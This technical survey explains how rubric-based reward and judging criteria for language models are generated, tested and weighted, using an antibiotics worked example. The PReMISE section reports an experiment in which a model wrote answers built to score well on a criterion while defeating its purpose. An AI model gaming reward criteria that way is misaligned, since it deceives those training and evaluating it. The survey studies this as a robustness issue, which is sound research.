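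CDRRM therefore diagnoses the answers before writing the rubric. A language model first assesses each answer separately, choosing the relevant dimensions from a list that includes factual accuracy, completeness and conciseness. For each finding, it records whether the answer passes or fails, the severity of any failure from 0 to 3, a supporting passage from the answer, and the part of the prompt that makes the point relevant. A second call reads both diagnoses and writes only as many rules as it needs to tell the answers apart. It is instructed not to assume from any label which answer is better. Finally, the model judges the pair using the new rubric, and the system keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the human label, which is the OpenRubrics filter applied to a list of two.

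The difference is clearest with the prompt "Is JavaScript a back end or front end language?" Of the two answers, the longer one broke off mid-sentence. A rubric written in one step required the answer to identify JavaScript as mainly a front-end language, mention the server software Node.js, and make clear that the language can do both jobs. These requirements are sensible, but both answers met them, so the judge chose the longer answer for its structure and detail. The rubric based on the diagnoses required a complete answer with a clear conclusion, and the truncated answer failed both requirements.

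CDRRM's rules are moderately abstract. They may not contain names or numbers from the answers unless the prompt requires them. In one geometry case, however, the rubric required the correct final value, $1+\sqrt{2}$, and the wrong answer broke this rule and one other. Such a specific rule is very effective if the generator has worked out which answer is correct, but otherwise the rubric will require an incorrect value.

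*CDRRM*'s trained generator reads both answers at judging time, while the trained OpenRubrics generator reads only the prompt. This advantage makes their benchmark scores hard to compare. In *CDRRM*'s own experiments, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.4% over three benchmarks with no rubric, 79.0% with one-step rubrics and 85.8% with *CDRRM*'s rubrics. Most of the gain over one-step rubrics came from RM-Bench, a test designed to catch judges that are swayed by style, where accuracy rose from 75.0% to 86.1%. The paper does not specify whether the generator of the one-step rubrics saw the answers, so the result is clearer evidence for profiling than for comparison.

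### Choosing which answers to contrast

Asking a generator to explain all 28 pairs among eight rollouts would take a lot of compute. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use only two pairs. Their policy is a search agent that answers factual questions by running web searches. Each rollout is a *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's reasoning, queries, search results and final answer. They rank the trajectories by how closely the words of the final answer match the known solution. They then show the generator the best trajectory beside the worst, and the best beside the second best.

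Comparing the best trajectory with the worst makes major failures stand out, because the two differ in many ways. Comparing the best with the runner-up, whose answer is of similar quality, leaves fewer and subtler differences to explain. If all the trajectories are right or all are wrong, the generator writes no criteria.

The generator's instructions also forbid criteria about the content of the answer, because the word match already measures that. The generator must instead identify behaviour that led some trajectories to succeed, such as forming a precise query or stopping once the evidence was sufficient. Each criterion describes what both high-scoring and low-scoring trajectories do. Ranking behaviour by outcome has a weakness, because an agent that reaches the right answer by luck after a careless search ranks first, and the generator may then treat the carelessness as a strength. As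 a partial safeguard, the system discards a draft if its scores barely vary within the group or tend to be higher for wrong answers.

ARBOR also abstracts differently from OpenRubrics, by comparing drafts from several questions. Once eight drafts have accumulated, a language model merges recurring patterns into one or two general criteria. In one example, three drafts from different questions each rewarded some version of establishing exactly who or what the question is about before searching for details such as a date of death. The merged criterion was then used to score 101 groups of trajectories. A criterion based on several questions is probably safer than one abstracted from a single list, because a chance difference between two trajectories is unlikely to recur in other questions. ARBOR keeps up to six merged criteria, applies two at a time, and drops those that stop distinguishing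 trajectories or no longer agree with correctness.

### Showing the scores as well as the order

A strict ranking does not show how far apart the answers are. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator four answers from UltraFeedback in descending order, each with its rank and its score out of ten. Equal scores count as ties, so the generator does not have to invent a reason for placing one tied answer above another. The instructions also describe the ranking as guidance rather than ground truth, and tell the generator to check that the prompt justifies each criterion. OpenRubrics does not tell the generator that it may question the order.

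The generator writes three to five criteria specific to the prompt and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The criteria may not reward length for its own sake, and each must also apply to other valid answers. They are more specific than those in OpenRubrics, which bans any reference to the topic, but less specific than criteria that copy the details of one good answer.

The rest of the method concerns scoring. For each criterion, a judge compares every pair among eight rollouts, which yields a table of win rates. A criterion gains weight if its win rates vary widely and loses weight if they closely follow those of another criterion. The system combines these weights with the generator's own and computes the reward for a rollout as

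$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

where $D^+$ is the distance of its weighted win rates from the best values in the group and $D^-$ the distance from the worst. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, this averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks, against 61.8 for the best rival method. When the judge scored each rollout separately instead of comparing pairs, the average fell to 57.9. Shen and colleagues varied the scoring and the weighting in these experiments but not the way the generator wrote the criteria, so the gains cannot be credited to showing it four scored answers.

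### Leaving the order to the generator

The DR Tulu generator has to sort the rollouts itself, and Shao and colleagues instruct it to work in four steps:

1. Group the responses by quality level.
2. Find the factors that separate the higher groups from the lower ones.
3. Check whether the existing criteria already cover those factors.
4. Select the criteria that best discriminate between responses.

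No later step checks the generator's sorting against an outside source. But Shao and colleagues argue that the generator has more information than the policy had when it wrote any one answer, because it can read the search results from all the rollouts. If four rollouts retrieved a trial that contradicts the fifth rollout's answer, the generator can rank that answer lower on that basis. This advantage is greatest for factual research questions and much smaller for tasks such as creative writing, where there is little to look up.

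OpenRubrics and CDRRM, which write each rubric from scratch, have no equivalent of the third step. DR Tulu adds criteria throughout training, so without this check the generator could describe the same difference again at every training step.

### Does comparing answers produce better criteria?

Liu and colleagues provide a relatively direct test in the ARBOR experiments. They trained search agents of three sizes with different additions to the basic reward for a correct answer, and measured average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks:

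| Reward | 4B policy | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 55.6% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Plus criteria written from the question and its known answer | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.7% |
| Plus contrastive criteria, each used once | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| Plus contrastive criteria, merged and reused | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

Contrastive criteria outperformed criteria written without seeing any trajectories by 1.6 to 3.4 points at every policy size. With the largest policy, however, they did slightly worse than no criteria at all until the system merged and reused them. Some of their advantage over the criteria written without trajectories may come from what the criteria were about or how the judge used them. The contrastive criteria concern search behaviour, whereas the others came from the question and its answer, and the judge applied those by giving each trajectory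 one overall rating from 1 to 10.

Fu and colleagues tested more generators. The first section gave some of their results on one benchmark, RewardBench-2. The averages over all three of their benchmarks give a clearer picture of how the generator's ability matters:

| Generator and judge | Prompt alone | Prompt and one sample answer | Comparison of several strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 27.9% |
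| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6% | 42.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.1% | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.5% | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% |

Comparing answers beats using the prompt alone by about 4 to 12 points for models with at least 7 billion parameters, but does worse than the prompt alone with the smallest model. With the GPT models, one sample answer does about as well as comparison, and with the two small Qwen models it does better. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing any answer, since a single one is enough to show the generator what the task involves in practice. But the comparisons were again among strong answers only, and the same model wrote and applied the rubrics in each row, so a low score may reflect poor judging as well as poor criteria.

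QUBRIC's experiment, described in the previous section, better isolates the effect of the contrast. It mattered on hard prompts but hardly at all on instruction-following benchmarks, which fits the division in OpenRubrics. If a task consists mostly of explicit requirements, the generator can copy the criteria from the prompt, and comparing responses adds few new ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Why won't antibiotics help my cold?" and eight answers fall into three quality tiers, with answers 1 to 3 at the top, 4 and 5 in the middle, and 6 to 8 at the bottom. A generator receives all eight answers with their tiers and searches for differences.

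The generator starts by comparing the top and bottom tiers. One of the top answers ends by telling the reader to see a doctor about a high fever or trouble breathing, while one of the bottom answers ends by advising rest and plenty of fluids. The generator can describe this difference generally, as "names warning signs that need a doctor", or specifically, as "tells the reader to seek care for high fever or trouble breathing". An answer that warned only about chest pain would meet the general criterion but not the specific one.

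Next, the generator compares the top tier with the middle tier. One top answer adds that unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, and a middle answer leaves this out. This difference suggests the criterion "mentions antibiotic resistance". The comparison doesn't establish whether the answer ranks higher because of this point or whether a thorough writer just happened to include it.

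The answers also vary in length, perhaps the easiest difference to notice, so the generator writes the criterion "exceeds 300 words". Whether meeting it should earn a reward or a penalty depends on where the long answers rank.

The last candidate, "says colds are viral", needs no comparison. It is the answer to the question, and a generator could write it from the prompt alone. Instructions like QUBRIC's, which ask for content that good and weaker answers share, would produce it even if all eight answers said so. The generator now has five candidates:

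| Label | Candidate criterion | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Says colds are viral | The question itself |
| B | Names warning signs that need a doctor | Top tier against bottom tier, in general terms |
| C | Exceeds 300 words | Variation in length |
| D | Mentions antibiotic resistance | Top tier against middle tier |
| E | Tells the reader to seek care for high fever or trouble breathing | Top tier against bottom tier, in specific terms |

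The methods in this section would treat the list very differently. None of the five items would pass the abstraction step in OpenRubrics unchanged, because each contains a medical topic or a number missing from the prompt. B might become "tells the reader when to seek expert help", and A "explains the underlying cause". The MatrixReward instructions would allow A and probably B, D and E as reasons to reward an answer, but not C. CDRRM requires every finding to point to something in the prompt and forbids new requirements. Since the question asks only why antibiotics won't help, a strict reading would keep only A. That would remove the warning signs, which could matter most to a reader who turns out to have pneumonia.

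## How can one tell whether a criterion separates good from poor responses?

A criterion can read well and still lead a judge to the wrong answer. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured this effect in *C2*. They trained two judges, built on the language models Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to pick the better of two answers. The same models without this training wrote five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated each rubric from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the prompt's intent and distinguished the two answers. The test used 300 pairs from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Each pair had at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 ("good") and at least one rated 1 or 2 ("poor").

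| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy, Tulu3 judge | Accuracy, Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| One chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| A good one | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| A poor one | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Good rubrics raised the two judges' accuracy by 8 and 14 points, while poor ones lowered it by 11 and 12 points, to below chance. One task was to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures. The poor rubric had one criterion that required a list for the results and another that forbade such lists. The good rubric required that the program work and follow the restriction.

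The criteria themselves may have less effect than the table suggests. GPT-5 gave low ratings to rubrics that favoured the worse answer, so a "good" rating partly reflected whether the rubric favoured the right one. Each rubric also opened with a passage of reasoning, which in some published examples states outright which answer is better. The judge may sometimes have adopted that verdict without applying the criteria. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that judges follow rubrics, but weaker evidence about which wordings help.

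### Training a judge to reject misleading rubrics

Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy starts by labelling rubrics according to their effect. For a pair whose better answer is known, they compute the judge's margin in favour of that answer when it reads rubric $r$:

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{better answer} \mid r) - \log p(\text{worse answer} \mid r)$$

The margin is $m_0$ without a rubric and $m(r)$ with rubric $r$. A rubric counts as helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_0)$ and as misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_0)$. Suppose the judge gives the better answer a probability of 60% without a rubric, so that $m_0 = 0.41$. A rubric that raises that probability to 80% has a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% gets neither label, because it reduces the margin but the judge still picks the better answer.

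They sampled 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs, looking for both helpful and misleading ones. If either kind was missing, they sampled for up to five more rounds, and they kept the strongest rubric of each kind. They found both kinds for 98% of the pairs with Tulu3 and 93% with Qwen3, so the same model could nearly always write a rubric favoring either response. A model's ability to justify a ranking is therefore very little evidence that the ranking or the rubric is right.

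The helpful and misleading rubrics then train both models. Preference tuning trains the generator to prefer the helpful rubric. GRPO trains the judge, which must label the rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing an answer. Choosing correctly counts for 0.6 of the judge's reward, labelling the rubric correctly for 0.3, and following the output format for 0.1. In use, the judge follows a rubric it labels helpful. If it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without one.

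To test this, the researchers varied the mix of good and poor rubrics. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while that of the C2 judge fell only from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu3 judge fell from 53% to 39% without C2 training and from 51% to 46% with it. When only 10% of the rubrics were poor, the C2-trained Tulu3 judge did slightly worse than the ordinary one, apparently because it rejected some useful rubrics.

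Including misleading rubrics in the training data improved accuracy the most. With Qwen3, the full system averaged 83.5% on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 82.0% with an untrained generator, to 81.2% with a judge that could not reject rubrics, and to 80.7% without misleading rubrics in the training data.

As a side effect, training for discrimination led to more rubrics with demands beyond the scope of the prompt, which are an easy way to tell two answers apart. Kawabata and Sugawara checked 80 rubrics from the untrained generator and 80 from the trained one without knowing which was which. The number with such demands rose from 10 to 15, while the number with only vague criteria fell from 27 to 4.

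Like the OpenRubrics filter, C2 tests a rubric as a whole, so it can't show which criteria make the rubric helpful. Identifying those criteria requires testing each one separately.

### Spread and separation

One can test a criterion by applying it to answers of known quality and comparing their marks. Asking a language model to pick out bad criteria by reading them is unreliable. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

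The eight answers to "Why won't antibiotics help my cold?" can serve as a test set. Suppose a judge marks the five candidate criteria as follows:

| Criterion | Top: 1, 2, 3 | Middle: 4, 5 | Bottom: 6, 7, 8 | Spread | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Says colds are viral | all three | both | all three | 0 | 0 |
| B. Names warning signs that need a doctor | all three | 4 | none | 0.25 | +1 |
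| C. Exceeds 300 words | 1 | 5 | 6, 7 | 0.25 | −1/3 |
| D. Mentions antibiotic resistance | all three | none | 8 | 0.25 | +2/3 |
| E. Tells the reader to seek care for high fever or trouble breathing | all three | 4 | none | 0.25 | +1 |

*Spread* is the variance of a criterion's marks over the whole set, whatever the order of the answers. If a share $p$ of the answers meet the criterion, then

$$\text{spread} = p(1-p).$$

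This is 0 when all or none of the answers meet it, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half do. *Separation* takes the order into account. It is the share of top-tier answers that meet the criterion minus the share of bottom-tier answers that do:

$$\text{separation} = p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{bottom}}$$

One can score a criterion by taking the fraction of top answers that meet it and subtracting the fraction of bottom answers that do. The score is +1 when all the top answers and none of the bottom ones meet the criterion, and −1 when the reverse is true. All the top answers and a third of the bottom ones meet criterion D, so its score is $3/3 - 1/3 = 2/3$. Criterion C is met by a third of the top answers and two thirds of the bottom ones, so its score is $1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$.

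Comparing the spread of scores eliminates A but doesn't separate B from C, since four of the eight answers meet each of them. A system that keeps the criteria with the most varied scores, as DR Tulu does, would rank the warning signs (B) and the word count (C) equally. If C then entered the rubric with a positive weight, it would affect the rewards as strongly as B while favouring two of the three worst answers.

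The two measures are connected. For a top and a bottom tier of equal size, with $p$ now the pass rate over just those two tiers,

$$p(1-p) = \frac{(p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{bottom}})^2}{4} + \frac{p_{\text{top}}(1-p_{\text{top}}) + p_{\text{bottom}}(1-p_{\text{bottom}})}{2}.$$

The first term comes from the difference between the tiers, and the second from differences within them. Among the six answers in the top and bottom tiers, the difference between the tiers accounts for all of B's spread, half of D's and one ninth of C's. A criterion therefore needs some spread to separate the tiers, but most of its spread may be unrelated to quality.

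Teachers have long applied the same test to exam questions. The *upper-lower discrimination index* is the share of high-scoring students who answer a question correctly minus the share of low-scoring students who do. In *The Selection of Upper and Lower Groups for the Validation of Test Items*, Truman Kelley (1939) worked out how large the two groups should be. Smaller, more extreme groups differ more, but larger groups give steadier figures, so Kelley settled on the top and bottom 27%. The exam version usually sorts students by their total score on the same exam, so an exam full of badly chosen questions can make a bad question look good. Separation avoids this problem by using a ranking from outside the rubric, but it carries over every error in that ranking.

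A separation of 0 does not make a criterion unimportant. A is the answer to the question, and an answer that failed it would be bad. Whether a criterion is essential has to be assessed in some other way. Aich and colleagues use a measure from educational testing, the content validity ratio, for which a panel of $N$ experts votes on each criterion. If $n$ of them call it essential, the ratio is

$$\frac{n - N/2}{N/2},$$

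so four votes out of five give 0.6. Their experts are five personas played by a language model, which makes the vote cheap but leaves it dependent on one model's opinion. Criterion A would probably get all five votes. It could stay in the rubric as a safeguard against later answers that fail it, even though it currently gives the policy no training signal.

### Selecting by the preferred direction

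*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method for writing one rubric that applies to every prompt in a data set, also uses length as an example. A language model reads 1,000 preference pairs and lists 5 to 15 differences for each. The system merges similar differences into criteria, drops those that cover too few of the original differences, and picks about 20 that are common and varied. This procedure favours criteria on which answers often differ. Answers differ in length in many pairs, but the longer one is preferred only about half the time.

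For preference pairs, separation is the share of pairs in which only the preferred answer meets the criterion, minus the share in which only the rejected answer does. If length distinguishes the two answers in 60 of 100 pairs and the longer answer is preferred in 30 of those, the separation is 0, even though all 60 pairs add to the spread.

Roy and colleagues therefore add a step that selects criteria by whether they favor the preferred answer. A judge scores both answers in each discovery pair from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The system keeps a criterion if the preferred answer scores higher in a large enough share of the pairs to which the criterion applies, and drops the others without trying to rewrite them.

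The researchers then gave the rubrics to three judges and tested them on up to 3,000 new pairs from each of four data sets. A judge either read the rubric and gave a verdict directly, or scored every criterion first. The table shows average accuracy over the data sets:

| Judge and procedure | No rubric | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct verdict | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
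| DeepSeek-V3, criteria first | 59.1% | 64.0% | 69.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, direct verdict | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, criteria first | 70.5% | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, direct verdict | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, criteria first | 68.7% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Selection raised the overall average from 65.0% to 68.6% and helped in all six settings. The gain was uneven across data sets. For DeepSeek-V3 giving direct verdicts, it was 9.3 points on UltraFeedback and between 1.0 and 1.8 points on the other three.

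The comparison with no rubric is less encouraging. The 59.1% is not a fair baseline, because DeepSeek-V3 often refused to fill in a form for scoring criteria when it had no criteria. In the other five settings, judges averaged 68.7% without a rubric, 65.1% with the rubric before selection and 68.5% after it. Selection removed the harm the criteria had done, but the remaining criteria added nothing to what these judges already considered. Rubrics written for individual prompts could help more, because they can include details that a general rubric has to leave out.

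Selection also reduced the share of UltraFeedback prompts to which the average criterion applied, from 58% to 34%. It did little to prevent gaming. When a language model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, 46.4% of attempts succeeded before selection and 43.2% after. The pairs used for selection contain ordinary answers, so a criterion that ranks those correctly may still fail on an answer written to exploit it.

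### Item response theory

The discrimination index depends on who takes the exam. A question that everyone in an advanced class answers correctly has an index of 0 for that class, but it might separate beginners well. Item response theory, the standard statistical framework for modern exams, addresses this by giving each question two properties that together determine how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

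Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the framework to rubrics. Criteria take the place of questions and rollouts the place of students. If a rollout has quality $z$, its probability of meeting a criterion is

$$P = \Phi\big(a(z - b)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The *difficulty* $b$ is the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The *discrimination* $a$ is how sharply that chance rises around this point. With $a = 1$, a rollout one unit above the difficulty meets the criterion 84% of the time. With $a = 2$, it does so 98% of the time.

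How much a mark reveals about quality depends on both properties. The measure is *Fisher information*:

$$I(z) = a^2\,\frac{\varphi\big(a(z-b)\big)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For $a = 1$, the information is 0.64 when the rollout's quality equals the difficulty, 0.44 one unit away, 0.13 two units away and about 0.01 three units away. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak to 2.55 but narrows it, so the information two units away is only 0.002. A criterion with high discrimination is therefore very useful for rollouts near its difficulty and almost useless for the rest. Criterion A in the antibiotics example would have a difficulty far below the quality of all eight answers, so we learn nothing new from marking it.

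Yazdani and colleagues train a separate network to predict a criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. They estimate each rollout's quality by finding the value that best explains all its marks, starting from the assumption that quality follows a bell curve. This estimate replaces the weighted sum as the reward in GRPO. They update the network with new marks as the policy changes.

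The new reward can differ between rollouts that have the same weighted sum. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and three criteria have equal weights, discriminations of 1, and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A rollout that meets only the easiest criterion gets an estimated quality of −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest gets −0.25. A weighted sum would give both a score of one third. In the model, meeting the hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality than meeting the easy one, and failing the easy one does not quite cancel it.

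The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on four data sets with eight rollouts per prompt and GPT-5.5 as judge. The table shows the average share of available rubric points that the trained policy earned:

| Reward used in training | Share of points |
|---|---|
| No training | 70.0% |
| Fixed points for each criterion | 73.8% |
| POW3R: points adjusted by how much marks differ between rollouts | 74.7% |
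| DIVA: criteria weighted by the variance of their scores | 73.1% |
| Item response model, difficulty taken from observed pass rates | 73.8–73.9% |
| Item response model, properties predicted from text | 75.2% |
| The same, with the network updated during training | 75.5% |

The full method beat fixed points by 1.7 points. On the data sets of medical and science questions, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on criteria that the untrained policy usually failed. Of the two methods that use spread to set weights, one did slightly better than fixed points and the other slightly worse.

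These gains are modest and may not generalize. Each condition had a single training run. The lead over fixed points in the share of criteria met was also 1.7 points with Qwen3.5-4B, but 0.1 with Llama-3.1-8B and −0.2 with Qwen3.5-2B. On two outside benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA, the lead was between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

Estimating a separate discrimination for each criterion barely improved predictions in one important test, in which each mark was hidden in turn and predicted from the others. The probability of ranking a met mark above an unmet one was 79.5% with the full model and 79.4% when every criterion had the same discrimination. Most of the predictive power seems to have come from estimates of how hard each criterion was to meet.

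**Leaving criteria unjudged.** Marking every criterion for every rollout was the slowest part of training. Fisher information offers a way to save some of that work. The system estimates the rollouts' current quality, judges the criterion with the highest total information for the group, updates the estimates and repeats. Yazdani and colleagues measured how many criteria they could skip while keeping a 95% correlation with the advantages from the full rubric:

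| How the system chose criteria | Share left unjudged |
|---|---|
| At random | 10.0% |
| By discrimination alone | 13.0% |
| By Fisher information, calculated once | 19.3% |
| By Fisher information, updated after each criterion | 21.0% |

Accepting a less exact reward saves more time. With half the criteria judged, a policy trained with the item response model scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric, and each training step took 24% to 29% less time on the medical and science data sets. Judging only half the criteria removed nearly all of the item response model's lead over ordinary GRPO.

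**Quality without an outside ranking.** The item response model has no ranking of the answers, so it infers their quality from the marks, assuming that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. Sorting students by their total score on the exam being evaluated has the same weakness. In the antibiotics example, answers that meet more of A to E mostly rank higher, so the inferred quality would roughly match the tiers. But suppose the rubric had four criteria about length and formatting instead of one, and that answers 1, 5, 6 and 7 met all four. Answers 6 and 7, from the bottom tier, would then meet five criteria each, and answers 2 and 3, from the top tier, only four. The model could easily rate long answers as good and treat mentioning warning signs as a poor indicator of quality. It also can't give C a negative discrimination, because the method requires $a$ to be positive.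 Finding criteria that poor answers meet more often than good ones requires an outside ranking.

### Chance findings in small sets

B's separation of +1 could be due to chance, because it rests on only six answers. A criterion that any answer meets with probability one half, like the irrelevant features discussed earlier, has a 1/64 chance of perfectly separating the three top answers from the three bottom ones. If a generator proposes 50 such criteria, the expected number with perfect separation is $50/64$, or about 0.8, and the chance of at least one is slightly better than even.

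Chance produces imperfect separation far more often than perfect separation. An irrelevant criterion has a 7/64 probability of a separation of at least +2/3, like D's, so 50 such candidates would include five or six on average. More than two thirds of irrelevant criteria would have a separation at least as far from 0 as C's −1/3. The data therefore do not support rewarding long answers, but they do not justify penalizing them either.

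The danger is greater than these figures suggest, because a generator chooses criteria by reading the answers and writing down whatever distinguishes them, rather than at random. It has therefore already searched many more features than it lists. Testing the criteria on the same answers mostly confirms that the generator described those answers correctly.

A criterion may separate the first two groups of answers only by chance, so it should be tested on answers the generator has not seen. There is no reason to expect a chance difference to recur in them. These can be new samples for the same prompt or answers set aside before the generator starts. They need their own quality ranking, made without using the criteria, and the judge should score them without knowing their tiers.

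A test on fresh answers can still discard good criteria. Suppose that 10 of 50 candidates are real, in the sense that 80% of good answers and 20% of poor answers meet them, and that the other 40 are irrelevant. The expected results depend on the number of fresh answers and on the separation required:

| Test on fresh answers | Real criteria kept, of 10 | Irrelevant criteria kept, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
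| Three top and three bottom, separation of 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Three top and three bottom, separation of at least 2/3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Ten top and ten bottom, separation of at least 1/2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

With six answers, a strict test rejects most of the real criteria, and a lenient one accepts several irrelevant ones. Twenty answers give a much better result, but sampling, ranking and judging twenty extra answers for every prompt takes a lot of compute.

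Pass rates measured in small groups of rollouts are noisy. Yazdani and colleagues compared the pass rates of the same criteria in separate groups of eight rollouts. Over all criteria, the correlation between groups was 94% to 96%, but this included many criteria that nearly every rollout met or nearly every rollout failed. For criteria with a true pass rate between 10% and 90%, the correlation was only 71% to 72%. Eight rollouts therefore give the least reliable pass rates for the criteria most able to separate answers. Estimates of separation are noisier still, because they compare two even smaller groups.

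Combining data from many prompts reduces the noise. Roy and colleagues can test a criterion on thousands of pairs because their rubric applies to the whole data set, but a criterion about the right dose of bicarbonate applies to one prompt and can't be tested on that many. Yazdani and colleagues partly address this by predicting a criterion's properties from its text, which lets their network use what it learned from similar criteria for other prompts. Its predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of only 38% to 48% with the observed ones. Even so, in the training experiment above, predictions from text led to better policies than difficulties calculated from pass rates.

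Testing a criterion on new answers guards only against differences that arise by chance. A criterion that describes a teacher model's habits will pass again on the teacher's new answers, and so will one that reflects a ranker's consistent preference for long answers. Detecting such criteria requires answers or rankings from a different source.

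## How is a useful set of criteria chosen and weighted?

A rubric can be poor even when each of its criteria separates good answers from poor ones, because several criteria may reward the same quality while none rewards some other quality. A rubric for the antibiotics question might give equal weight to B (names warning signs), D (mentions antibiotic resistance) and E (tells the reader to seek care for high fever or trouble breathing). Answer 4, from the middle tier, meets B and E and scores 2/3. Answer 8, from the bottom tier, meets only D and scores 1/3.

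Criteria B and E have the same marks on all eight answers, so E adds no information about the answers, but including it doubles the weight on warning signs. That happened to help here. Dropping E ties answers 4 and 8 at 1/2, and doubling B's weight restores the gap. Removing a duplicate therefore also changes the weights, and someone has to decide whether the doubled weight was justified.

Weights can't make up for missing criteria. Answer 5, also from the middle tier, meets none of the three criteria, so it scores 0, behind answer 8. The rubric is missing whatever makes answer 5 better than answer 8, and no weights can put answer 5 ahead unless one of them is negative.

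### Auto-Rubric: a small set with varied meanings

Auto-Rubric, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, present as a way to build a judge without training a model, produces one rubric for all prompts:

1. *Propose.* A language model reads a preference pair with its label and writes criteria that explain the preference.
2. *Verify.* A judge uses those criteria to choose between the two answers. If it chooses wrongly, the generator revises them, up to ten times.
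3. *Compress.* After every ten pairs, the new criteria join those already kept, and an algorithm selects a varied subset.
4. *Organise.* A language model arranges the final criteria under five headings, each with concrete checks.

Revision raised the share of rubrics that reproduced people's labels on pairs of answers from 86.1% to 95.8%. This is weak evidence that the criteria are right, because a model can nearly always write a rubric that favours either answer.

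The compression step aims to cover as many different meanings as possible with few criteria. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. For a set $R$ whose vectors form the columns of a matrix $E$, the objective is the *coding rate*:

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\right)$$

The determinant grows with the volume that the vectors span, and $\varepsilon$, here 0.5, sets how small a difference between vectors counts. At each step the algorithm adds the criterion that most raises the coding rate $C$. Suppose all vectors have length 1, B and D have unrelated meanings, and B and E have a cosine similarity of 0.9. B alone gives a coding rate of 0.80. Adding D raises it to 1.10, adding E raises it only to 0.88, and adding an exact copy of B leaves it at 0.80, so the algorithm would choose D.

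The coding rate would be just as high with C, "exceeds 300 words", if C is equally unrelated to B, because it measures variety of meaning and not whether a criterion favours better answers. Only the verification step can exclude C, and it tests each pair's criteria together.

Selection stopped after 70 pairs, when new batches no longer raised the coding rate. By then there were about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues then used the rubric with several judges. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, it raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 81.8% to 84.6%. A reward model of the same size and family, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 82.0%, though another 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 90.9%. Inverse Constitutional AI, the earlier method that distils preferences into principles, scored 84.5% with the same judge. Auto-Rubric beat it by a wider margin with Qwen3-32B (86.3% to 83.5%) but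 scored lower with Qwen3-14B (84.6% to 85.6%).

The better evidence for the selection step comes from replacing it with random selection. With Qwen3-32B, the judge scored 75.6% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric, 79.1% with randomly selected criteria and 82.3% with criteria chosen by coding rate. About half the gain therefore came from having verified criteria at all.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much each of the five headings contributes by removing it and recording the drop in accuracy. The drops ranged from 3.7 points for fidelity to the story or context to 7.1 for clarity and structure. They took this as a sign that the headings complement each other. But removing a heading also removes its weight, so accuracy can fall even if another heading carries the same information. In the antibiotics example, removing E would lower accuracy even though B has identical marks.

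### RRD: splitting broad criteria

Two criteria can have different meanings and still rise and fall together. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, allow for this by starting from the probability that a rubric picks the wrong answer. They treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two answers is better. Let $\mu$ hold the criteria's average leanings towards the better answer, $\Sigma$ the covariances of their errors, and $w$ their weights. If every criterion leans the right way and the errors are not too extreme, then

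$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right).$$

If $m$ criteria have equal weights, equal leanings and equal error variances, and their errors all correlate at $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria in this bound. With $\rho = 0.3$, seven criteria are worth 2.5 and twenty are worth 3.0, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. Adding criteria helps a lot only if they fail on different answers.

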